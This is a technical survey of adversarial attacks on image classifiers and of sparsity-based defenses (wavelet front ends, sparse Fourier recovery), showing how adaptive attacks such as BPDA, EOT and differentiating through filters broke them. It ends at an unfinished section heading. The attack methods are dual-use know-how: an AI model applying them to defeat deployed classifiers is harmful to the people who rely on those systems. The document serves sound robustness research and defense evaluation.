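# Sparsity and winner-take-all defenses against adversarial examples, and how they were broken

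## Adversarial examples, feature interference and the argument for sparsity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph, with pixel changes too small to see. A network that recognised the original gives the altered version a wrong label, often with high confidence. Among the many proposed defenses, one family relies on sparsity, which means keeping a few large values and setting the rest to zero, either in a filter applied to the image first or in the network's own layers. These defenses did well in their designers' tests, but several failed when other people designed attacks using knowledge of how they worked. Those results are relevant to a newer proposal that networks are vulnerable partly because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so packing in fewer should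 make them more robust.

### Perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. A changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "benign" for a malicious program.

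The bars around $x'-x$ stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and $\ell_0$ counts the pixels changed. The same change can have very different sizes under different norms. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 1,024 pixels and so 3,072 colour values. Shifting every value by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight brightness levels out of 256, gives a change with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.031, an $\ell_2$ size of 1.7 and an $\ell_1$ size of 95. Many published results on CIFAR-10 use this $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031.

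Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets are a poor match for real threats, since a real attacker may have no reason to keep the change small. They defend the budgets as a minimum test, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

Researchers who propose a defense also have to state what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, the architecture and the code of the defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption, based on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. A defense may still keep a secret that works like a key, such as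 random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. True robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the worst permitted perturbation, which is usually intractable to compute for a large network. Researchers therefore measure accuracy under the best attack they have. Every reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack can only lower it.

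### How an attack finds the perturbation

The simplest account of why tiny changes do so much damage comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a single unit that multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the sum by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving each one by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The sum then grows by

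$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 0.031 that comes to about 95 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size does very little by comparison, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of $w$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and the sign of its gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient and called this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4% with a generous budget of $\epsilon = 0.25$.

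They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Later measurements suggest that this is not a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear pieces that make up a network's function. It found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lay on different pieces, and that the network was considerably less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Still, many small terms with the same sign do add up in a single linear unit, and the argument for sparsity builds on this.

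Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. It became the standard attack through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In its $\ell_\infty$ form one step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the budget around the original image. Follow one pixel that starts at 0.500, with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.008. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. Suppose its sign at this pixel is positive. The pixel goes to 0.508, and if the sign stays positive, to 0.516 and 0.524 in the next two steps. The fourth step would take it to 0.532, which is outside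 the budget, so the clipping puts it at 0.531. All the other pixels move at the same time, each by its own sign, and the attacker computes a new gradient before every step.

Attackers usually start at a random point inside the budget and restart several times. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that PGD finds about as bad a perturbation as any gradient-based method. They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defense that generates adversarial examples throughout training and fits the model to them, to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation the attack can find. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. That figure is modest, but it has held up better than most and is a useful yardstick for the sparsity defenses.

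### Gradient masking and the tools against it

PGD relies on a useful gradient, so a defense can defeat it either by removing the adversarial examples or by making the gradient useless while the adversarial examples remain. The second is called gradient masking, a term from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, also showed how to get around masking without using the defended model's gradient. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records the labels, trains a substitute network on them, attacks the substitute, and uses the resulting images against the original model. If a model's gradient is not masked, an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. But in one of the paper's tests, on a defended model trained on small perturbations, attacks that used the model's own gradient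 succeeded 10% of the time, while attacks through the substitute succeeded 39% of the time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Some defenses contained an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that any single gradient was a noisy sample, or ran a computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Their list of warning signs is still useful: a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or an attack that falls short of 100% success even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

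For operations without a usable derivative they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let $q$ be a filter that the image passes through and $c$ the loss as a function of the filtered image. By the chain rule the gradient the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x\, c(q(x)) = J_q(x)^\top\, \nabla c\,(q(x)),$$

where $J_q$ is the matrix of the filter's derivatives. If $q$ rounds or cuts off values, $J_q$ is zero or undefined and the product is useless. The attacker picks a smooth function $g$ that behaves roughly like $q$ and uses its derivatives instead:

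$$\nabla_x\, c(q(x)) \approx J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla c\,(q(x)).$$

The forward pass still runs the real filter, so the loss is the true loss of the defended model. Only the backward pass uses the stand-in $g$. Athalye and colleagues report that using $g$ on both passes worked much less well or failed completely. If the filter returns something close to its input, as a denoiser does, $g$ can be the identity. Then $J_g$ drops out, and the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image. The same method works for a layer in the middle of a network.

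A defense called thermometer encoding shows how much can depend on this. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope. The designers' own attack, built for such discrete inputs, left 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps on the backward pass, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. A version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, presumably because the model had trained against the weaker attack.

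For randomness the tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let $L_r(x)$ be the loss on image $x$ when the defense makes the random draw $r$, and $\bar{L}(x)$ the average of that loss over all possible draws. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $n$ separate draws:

$$\nabla \bar{L}(x) \approx \frac{\nabla L_{r_1}(x) + \nabla L_{r_2}(x) + \cdots + \nabla L_{r_n}(x)}{n}.$$

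In practice, the attacker runs the defense $n$ times on the same image at every step and averages the gradients. One of the nine defenses randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten random draws. An attacker can combine the two tools when a defense is both random and non-differentiable.

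A defense therefore has to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of it. Standard attacks come with settings that suited earlier models, so a new defense may stop them without making the model more robust. Carlini and colleagues point out that a failed gradient attack does not mean that fewer adversarial perturbations exist. Even many failed attacks cannot prove that a defense works, though a single successful one refutes it.

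Even a sincere adaptive evaluation may miss a successful attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses, two of which relied on sparsity. Almost all thirteen had come with an adaptive evaluation, and breaking them required no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

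### Features, superposition and interference

The attacks above treat the network as a function from pixels to loss. To understand why zeroing values inside the network might help, we need some idea of what those values represent. The most widely used account today comes from interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in detail.

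A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: a curve in an image, a dog's snout, the fact that a text is in French. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. Their working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the values of a layer's units. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ says how strongly the feature is present, the layer's activation vector is

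$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

A layer with $d$ units can fit at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A network can use these to represent more features than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), so this arrangement introduces substantial error. It is still worthwhile because features that are rarely present are rarely present together. In this literature, "sparse" describes features that are each missing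 from most inputs, whereas the defenses make the units or coefficients sparse.

Large networks are likely to do the same. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) mention ResNet-18, a common image classifier that has to distinguish 1,000 classes using a 512-dimensional representation.

The price is interference. To read off feature $j$, a later layer projects the activation vector onto $v_j$. With directions of length 1 this gives

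$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is a spurious contribution from the other active features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$. If all directions were at right angles, the overlaps and the sum would be zero.

Suppose that 20 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and that an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each adds only $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ to the target's reading, but together they add 0.10, although the target feature itself has not changed. If the 20 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.02. The attacker gets the larger error by aligning the signs. The total is again $\epsilon m n$, with features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights.

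Networks have some protection against this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how a model can learn a negative bias, a constant that it subtracts before setting negative values to zero. A bias of 0.05 removes a single stray contribution of 0.005 but only reduces the coordinated 0.10 to 0.05. Gorton and Lewis add that the remaining error can then pass to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit a new set of overlaps.

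How much the overlaps help an attacker depends on the norm, and in this example they help most under $\ell_\infty$. If the attacker could set features directly and change each by at most 0.05, changing the target alone would move its reading by 0.05, and changing the other 20 as well would move it by 0.15. Under an $\ell_2$ bound, the attacker has to divide one total length among the 21 features, and the best division moves the reading only about 10% further than changing the target alone. Real attackers set pixels, so they have to find a pixel change that raises all 20 features at once. The readout formula does not show whether such a change exists within the bound.

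### Fewer terms, smaller sum

The argument for sparsity is that if the damage is a sum of many small terms, a mechanism that sets most of them to zero reduces the total. If only 4 of the 20 interfering features stay active, the same attack moves the target by 0.02 instead of 0.10. The gain is smaller under an $\ell_2$ budget, because the attacker can shift the perturbation used on the other 16 features to the remaining 4, so the movement falls only to about 0.045.

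The calculation assumes that the same 4 terms survive whatever the attacker does. But a rule chooses the survivors, usually by size, from the perturbed input. An attacker who can push one value out of the chosen set and another into it changes the output by whole values, and the bound on the small terms does not cover that change.

Hardly any designers of sparsity defenses argued in terms of features and overlaps. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) come closest in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, where they start from the same sum over pixels as Goodfellow and colleagues. They aimed to confine the attacker to a smaller subspace. If a filter keeps $K$ of an image's $N$ coefficients, only the part of the perturbation that falls on those $K$ gets through. A follow-up, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), puts the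 reduction for linear classifiers at a factor of roughly $K/N$. Marzi and colleagues also appeal to human vision, suggesting that people ignore small disturbances because they attend to the few things that stand out.

The best-known winner-take-all defense had nearly the opposite motive. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy the gradient. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, and sought a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". This was a bold aim given the previous year's work on gradient masking.

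A third, older motive is to imitate biology. Xiao and colleagues trace winner-take-all units back to models of neural circuits from the 1980s.

The superposition explanation came after most of this work. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples, based on evidence from toy models that they called preliminary. Gorton and Lewis suggested that superposition may be the primary cause. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so some attacks may work in other ways. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* presents contrary evidence that adversarial training can make a network more robust while the number of features it represents goes up.

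None of these works set out to explain the sparsity defenses. Gorton and Lewis come closest to the sparsity argument when they remark that having fewer features active should tend to make a model more robust, because fewer units would be switched on to let gradients through. That could mean that a perturbation has fewer routes to the output, or only that a gradient attack has less gradient to follow.

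## Input filters that keep the largest coefficients in a fixed basis

Sparsity is easiest to enforce in front of the network. A filter rewrites the image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, keeps the few largest coefficients, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image for the classifier. A few large coefficients carry most of an image's content, a fact that JPEG compression also relies on. In 2018 two groups used such filters as defenses. Upamanyu Madhow's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, targeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which change every pixel slightly. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, targeted $\ell_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount.

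### The front end and the damage it lets through

For an image $x$ with $N$ pixels, take $N$ patterns $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N$ that each have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Such a set is an orthonormal basis. The coefficient of pattern $k$ is $\psi_k^\top x$, and the image is exactly the sum of all the patterns weighted by their coefficients. The Santa Barbara group's "sparsifying front end" keeps only the $K$ coefficients that are largest in absolute value. If $S$ is the support, the output is

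$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in S} (\psi_k^\top x)\,\psi_k.$$

The group chose wavelets as the patterns, which are short wave-like shapes at various positions and scales. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, keeping between 1% and 5% of the coefficients worked best. Keeping 2% leaves about 16 numbers to represent each digit. The group retrained each classifier on filtered images, and the filter then reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97% for a four-layer network.

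A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$. As with Goodfellow and colleagues' single unit, the worst perturbation $e$ moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$.

Put the front end in place, and suppose for the moment that the perturbation does not change which coefficients survive. The filter then passes the clean image's coefficients plus whatever part of $e$ lies along the $K$ surviving patterns. Write $P = \sum_{k \in S} \psi_k \psi_k^\top$ for the projection onto those patterns. The score changes by $w^\top P e$, which equals $(Pw)^\top e$ because $P$ is symmetric. By the same argument as before, the worst case is now

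$$\epsilon \|Pw\|_1,$$

and the attacker's best move is to follow the signs of $Pw$ instead of those of $w$. The defense helps to the extent that $\|Pw\|_1$ is smaller than $\|w\|_1$.

### Is the reduction really K/N?

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* gives a factor of roughly $K/N$ for the reduction in damage, which would mean a fiftyfold reduction when the filter keeps 2% of the coefficients. The proofs support that figure for an attacker who knows the classifier but ignores the filter, which the paper calls the semi-white box case. They assume that the classifier's weights are independent random numbers centred on zero. Such weights spread evenly over all $N$ patterns, so on average $K/N$ of the damage gets through.

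An attacker who also knows the filter does better. For this case the group proves the bound

$$\epsilon \|Pw\|_1 \le \epsilon \sum_{k \in S} |\psi_k^\top w| \, \|\psi_k\|_1.$$

Each surviving pattern now contributes in proportion to its $\ell_1$ norm. A pattern of length 1 that covers $s$ pixels evenly has an $\ell_1$ norm of $\sqrt{s}$, so the attacker gains more from wide patterns. The group assumes that these norms grow no faster than $\log N$ and gets a factor of order $K\,\mathrm{polylog}(N)/N$, where $\mathrm{polylog}(N)$ is some power of $\log N$.

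At the size of an MNIST image, the extra factor is not negligible. If the filter keeps 16 of 784 coefficients, $K/N$ is 2%. If the patterns it keeps cover 16 pixels each and don't overlap, 8% of the damage gets through, four times $K/N$. If every pattern covers the whole image, as in a Fourier basis, about $\sqrt{K/N}$, or 14%, gets through, a sevenfold reduction. The group concludes that wavelets should work better than cosine waves because they are more localised. However, the largest coefficients of an image often belong to the coarse wavelets, which are the least localised.

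The assumption of random weights is the weaker one. Training on filtered images probably pushes a classifier's weights toward the patterns that tend to survive the filter, since the training images contain only those patterns. An attacker can then reach more than $K/N$ of the weight. The theorems describe an average over random classifiers, and a trained classifier may be much more vulnerable.

### When the same coefficients survive

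All of this supposed a fixed support. A perturbation within the budget can move coefficient $k$ by at most $\epsilon\|\psi_k\|_1$. In the worst case the weakest survivor shrinks by its maximum while a discarded coefficient grows by its own. If the clean image is exactly sparse, so that the discarded coefficients start at zero, the support cannot change as long as

$$\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon} > 2 \max_k \|\psi_k\|_1,$$

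where $\lambda$ is the size of the weakest survivor.

This is correct, but few images can meet the condition at the perturbation sizes the group tested. Most wavelets have entries that sum to zero. For pixels between 0 and 1, the coefficient of such a wavelet can be at most half the wavelet's $\ell_1$ norm. If the smallest kept coefficient belongs to such a wavelet, it would have to exceed 80% of its maximum possible value at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the condition cannot hold at all at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Real images are also only approximately sparse, so $\lambda$ must be replaced by the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one, which may be tiny.

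The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the group also counted how many surviving coefficients each image shared with its attacked version. They report that the set of surviving coefficients stayed approximately the same for most images. For the rest, an attacker could distort the filtered image considerably by changing which coefficients survived. But the overlap looked almost the same whether the defense failed or succeeded, so these changes were probably not the main cause of failure.

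An attack can also work through the coefficients that the filter keeps. A small perturbation cannot switch on a coefficient that is safely below the threshold, but the filter passes a large coefficient along with any perturbation added to it. In *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs*, a later paper from the same group, Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020) concede that sparsity alone cannot be enough for this reason. The learned-dictionary defense that Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) present in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* therefore reduces each remaining coefficient to its sign.

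### From linear classifiers to networks

The group extends the argument to deep networks by treating them as locally linear. The usual activation function, the ReLU, passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit acts as a switch. With every switch held in place, each output score before the final normalisation is a linear function of the image, $y(x) = w_{eq}(x)^\top x - b_{eq}(x)$, in which the weights and the offset depend on the switches. Write $w_{eq}$ and $b_{eq}$ for their values at the clean image and $\bar{w}_{eq}$ and $\bar{b}_{eq}$ for their values at the perturbed one. The score then changes by

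$$\bar{w}_{eq}^\top e + \left[(\bar{w}_{eq} - w_{eq})^\top x - (\bar{b}_{eq} - b_{eq})\right].$$

The first term has the same form as for a linear classifier, and the filter shrinks it in the same way. The bracket comes entirely from switches that flip. Under further assumptions about random weights and small steps, the group proves that the share of flipped switches goes to zero as the image size grows. In their tests, only a small percentage flipped in any one step of 0.01.

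But an attack takes many steps, and the flips accumulate. The group acknowledges that an attacker may sometimes do better by using the whole perturbation budget at once to flip many switches and exploit the bracketed term. Their analysis does not bound the damage from this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports measurements showing that networks are markedly less linear in adversarial directions, which is another reason to doubt that the first term accounts for an attack's full effect.

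The local model also led to a new attack. For each of the nine wrong digits, the attacker subtracts the linear weights for the correct digit's score from those for the wrong digit's score, projects the difference onto the patterns the filter keeps, and shifts each pixel according to the sign of the result. The attacker then picks the digit that gains the most. The fast gradient sign method instead follows the gradient of the training loss, which combines all the labels, so it moves less directly toward any one of them.

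### What the group's own attacks found

The filter worked well in early tests. Marzi and colleagues used an attack budget equivalent to 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale against a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 98.20% to 0%. With it, accuracy was 97.31% when the attacker ignored the filter and 94.62% when the attacker took it into account. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, then tested a four-layer network on all ten digits. At a budget of 0.25, their one-step white-box attack left 84.04% accuracy with the filter and 8.87% without it.

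One-step attacks are weak evidence. In the full paper the group lowered the budget to 0.2, kept 3.5% of the coefficients and tried stronger attacks on the same kind of network:

| Attack, budget 0.2 | No defense | With the front end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear attack | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Fast gradient sign, iterated | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| Locally linear attack, iterated | 7.36% | 74.38% |
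| Fast gradient sign, iterated with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

To their credit, the designers tried up to three ways of getting a gradient through the filter and reported the most damaging one for each attack. The first was BPDA with the identity as a stand-in for the filter, the second used the projection onto the patterns the filter kept for the clean image, and the third recomputed which patterns were kept as the image changed. Accuracy under PGD was 64.62%, 65.48% and 61.04%, respectively.

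The group developed the third method after the white-box attack on the linear classifier did worse than the attack that ignored the filter. This happened when more coefficients survived or the attack budget was larger, and it suggested a flaw in the white-box attack, since more knowledge should never hurt an attacker. The group thought the attack was targeting the clean image's support while the filter was already using a different one. The third method updates the support at each step, which made the attack stronger in those cases.

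In the table, restarts lowered accuracy more than extra steps did. With the identity stand-in and steps of 0.05, a single run of the iterated fast gradient sign method left about 75% accuracy after both 20 and 1,000 steps. Using a hundred random starting points lowered accuracy by ten points or more. So single runs were getting stuck and missing adversarial examples within the budget, and nobody knows whether a hundred starts found most of them. Mądry and colleagues saw no such variation between runs when they restarted PGD on their own networks.

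The group also ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimizes the $\ell_2$ size of the change. It cut accuracy with the front end to 0.92%. The group did not count the attack as a success because about 94% of the resulting images exceeded the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. That is fair for the $\ell_\infty$ claim, since the attack does not enforce that budget, but the filter is still vulnerable to an attacker who may change a few pixels by more than 0.2.

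In 2020 tests by Bakiskan and colleagues, a small adversarially trained network kept 86.7% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at the larger budget of 0.3. The networks and attack settings differ, but the front end is clearly not competitive with adversarial training. The group presented it as a complement to methods that change the training, and limited its experiments to MNIST and small networks.

No independent attack on the front end appears to have been published. It was not among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, so the 61.04% comes only from the designers' own attacks. That figure is probably too high, given how much the restarts mattered. Still, the difference between 61% and the undefended network's 5% at this budget is real unless a better attack removes it.

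### A sparse Fourier transform against changed pixels

The $\ell_0$ setting of Bafna and colleagues is closer to some physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign or a printed patch held in front of a camera. Keeping only the largest coefficients does not work in this setting, because a single pixel with an extreme value spreads into every frequency and swamps the true coefficients. The filter has to identify the corrupted pixels and recover the image underneath them at the same time.

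Suppose the attacked image is $y = x + e$. The clean image $x$ needs only about $k$ coefficients in the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses. The corruption $e$ is non-zero on at most $t$ pixels. Bafna and colleagues recover $x$ with iterative hard thresholding, which keeps a running estimate of each part and updates both in every round:

$$\hat{x}^{(i+1)} = H_k\!\left(F(y - e^{(i)})\right), \qquad e^{(i+1)} = H_t\!\left(y - F^{-1}\hat{x}^{(i)}\right).$$

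Here $F$ is the transform, $\hat{x}$ holds the estimated coefficients, and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. The method subtracts the estimated corruption from the input and keeps the strongest frequencies of what remains. It then subtracts the estimated image from the input and keeps the pixels with the largest differences.

A flat grey image of 16 pixels shows how this converges. Every pixel is 0.5 until the attacker sets one to 1.0. Let $k$ and $t$ both be 1, so the filter may keep one frequency and treat one pixel as corrupted. In the first round, the strongest frequency is the constant one, so the image estimate is the average brightness, 0.531. The suspected corruption is the brightest pixel's full value, 1.0. Subtracting it overcorrects, and the second estimate is 0.469, followed by 0.502, 0.498 and 0.500. If the attacker had set the pixel to 100, the estimate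 would still have settled at 0.5, whereas keeping the strongest frequency just once would have given 6.7.

The method works because an image built from a few frequencies has to spread over many pixels, so it cannot look much like a change to a few pixels. Bafna and colleagues turn this into a theorem. After enough rounds, the error in the recovered coefficients is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{kt}{n}}\;\|\text{discarded coefficients of the clean image}\|_2,$$

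where $n$ is the number of pixels. The size of the corruption has dropped out, and only the number of changed pixels matters. They also remark that no algorithm could do this for $\ell_\infty$ noise, where the corruption may itself consist of a few frequencies.

The theorem holds only under a severely limiting condition. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, point out that its statement omits the proof's requirement that $t$ be at most of order $n/k$. Their version, with explicit constants, requires $c\,k\,t < n/27$, where $c \geq 1$ depends on the transform. For MNIST, $n/27$ is about 29, and Bafna and colleagues kept $k = 40$ coefficients, so the guarantee does not cover even one changed pixel. To satisfy the condition on MNIST, Dhaliwal and Hambrook had to cut $k$ to 4 and allow at most three changed pixels.

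### The claim of 77.7% at 55 pixels

Bafna and colleagues trained a small network on images compressed to their top 40 coefficients, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. They then generated adversarial examples for that network, ran them through the filter and classified the results. The first attack, JSMA, uses the network's derivatives to pick influential pixels. With 55 pixels changed, accuracy was 31.1% on the attacked images and 77.7% after filtering. The second, an $\ell_0$ attack by Carlini and Wagner, changes a different number of pixels in each image. It reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 0%, and the filter raised it to 72.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the same attack reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and the filter raised it to 85.7%. In the Carlini and Wagner tests, Bafna and colleagues gave the filter the true number of changed pixels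 for each image.

JSMA was a weak attack. Even with 55 changed pixels, the network without the filter still had 31% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner's attack typically breaks an undefended network by changing about 15. Tramèr and colleagues had another reason to doubt the 77.7% accuracy reported with the filter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which included a study with human judges, reports that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. A model that keeps its old answer on such an image is wrong. Not every digit is that easy to redraw, so this does not rule out 77.7%, but a true robust accuracy that high would be surprising with 55 changed pixels, more than twice as many.

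The more basic problem was that none of these attacks was designed to defeat the filter. The paper has a short section on such "reverse engineering attacks" but does not test any. It says it is unclear how anyone would carry one out, because it considers the defense non-differentiable. As a precaution, it suggests starting the algorithm from random estimates, but the experiments did not do this because existing attacks did not target the filter. Random starts would probably have helped little. The recovery guarantee holds from any starting point, so where the algorithm works as intended, the start should hardly affect the result, and an attacker can average over any variation that remains.

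A year later, Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended the defense to $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and evaluated it in the same way, by correcting adversarial images generated for the network. They too thought the recovery step looked difficult to attack. On MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15, their version raised accuracy from 4.9% to 74.7%. Their guarantee does little to explain this gain, because at this budget it allows a recovery error with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 159, while a completely white MNIST image has a norm of only 28.

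### Differentiating through the filter

Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense easily because they found that the filter is differentiable after all. Each round consists of a linear transform, a subtraction and a selection of the largest entries. The derivative of the selection is 1 for entries it keeps and 0 for entries it drops, and is undefined only when two entries tie. Once the filter is rewritten in an automatic differentiation library, the library can compute gradients through all the rounds, so the attacker does not need to approximate the filter with BPDA.

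Tramèr and colleagues placed the filter in front of the network, treated the two as a single function, and ran Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_0$ attack on it unchanged. The attack searches for an adversarial example by gradient descent, here for up to 500 iterations, then freezes some pixels at their original values and repeats the search with the rest, until it has narrowed the changes to a small set of pixels. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for a model with no defense, and Tramèr and colleagues put the difference within the margin of error. They had also chosen a faster version of the attack that produces larger changes than necessary, so the true median is probably lower.

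With a median of 14.8, half the images fail with fewer than 15 changed pixels. Accuracy at 55 pixels is therefore at most about 50%, and probably far lower, compared with the original 77.7%. The paper by Bafna and colleagues also describes a variant for large printed patches, which searches an ImageNet photograph for the block whose removal leaves the sparsest image. It raised accuracy on patched photographs from 12.0% to 59.7%. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack this variant, and Bafna and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

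### Why recovering the image did not protect the classifier

Bafna and colleagues hoped that the recovered image would be so close to the clean one that no adversarial example would fit in the remaining distance, but they admitted that this might not always hold. The theorem limits the distance but doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same within it. For their MNIST settings, it doesn't limit the distance either. With 40 coefficients and 15 changed pixels, $\sqrt{kt/n}$ is 0.87, and the two kinds of signal are too similar for the algorithm to separate reliably.

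The filter splits the attacked image into a part that a few frequencies can express and a part that a few pixels can express, and discards the second part. An attacker who targets the network without the filter chooses pixels for their effect on the network alone, and much of the resulting perturbation looks like isolated dots, which the filter removes. An attacker who can differentiate through the filter can instead choose pixels whose combined effect ends up in the part that the filter keeps.

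The classifier also depends on that part. The network can tell all ten digits apart using forty coefficients, so those coefficients can express the difference between a 4 and a 9. The Santa Barbara front end has a milder form of the same weakness, because the attacker there may change each pixel only slightly. In both defenses, the filter discards directions that the retrained classifier had largely stopped using, and the attacker can still change the ones it relies on.

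## Networks that choose their active units at random

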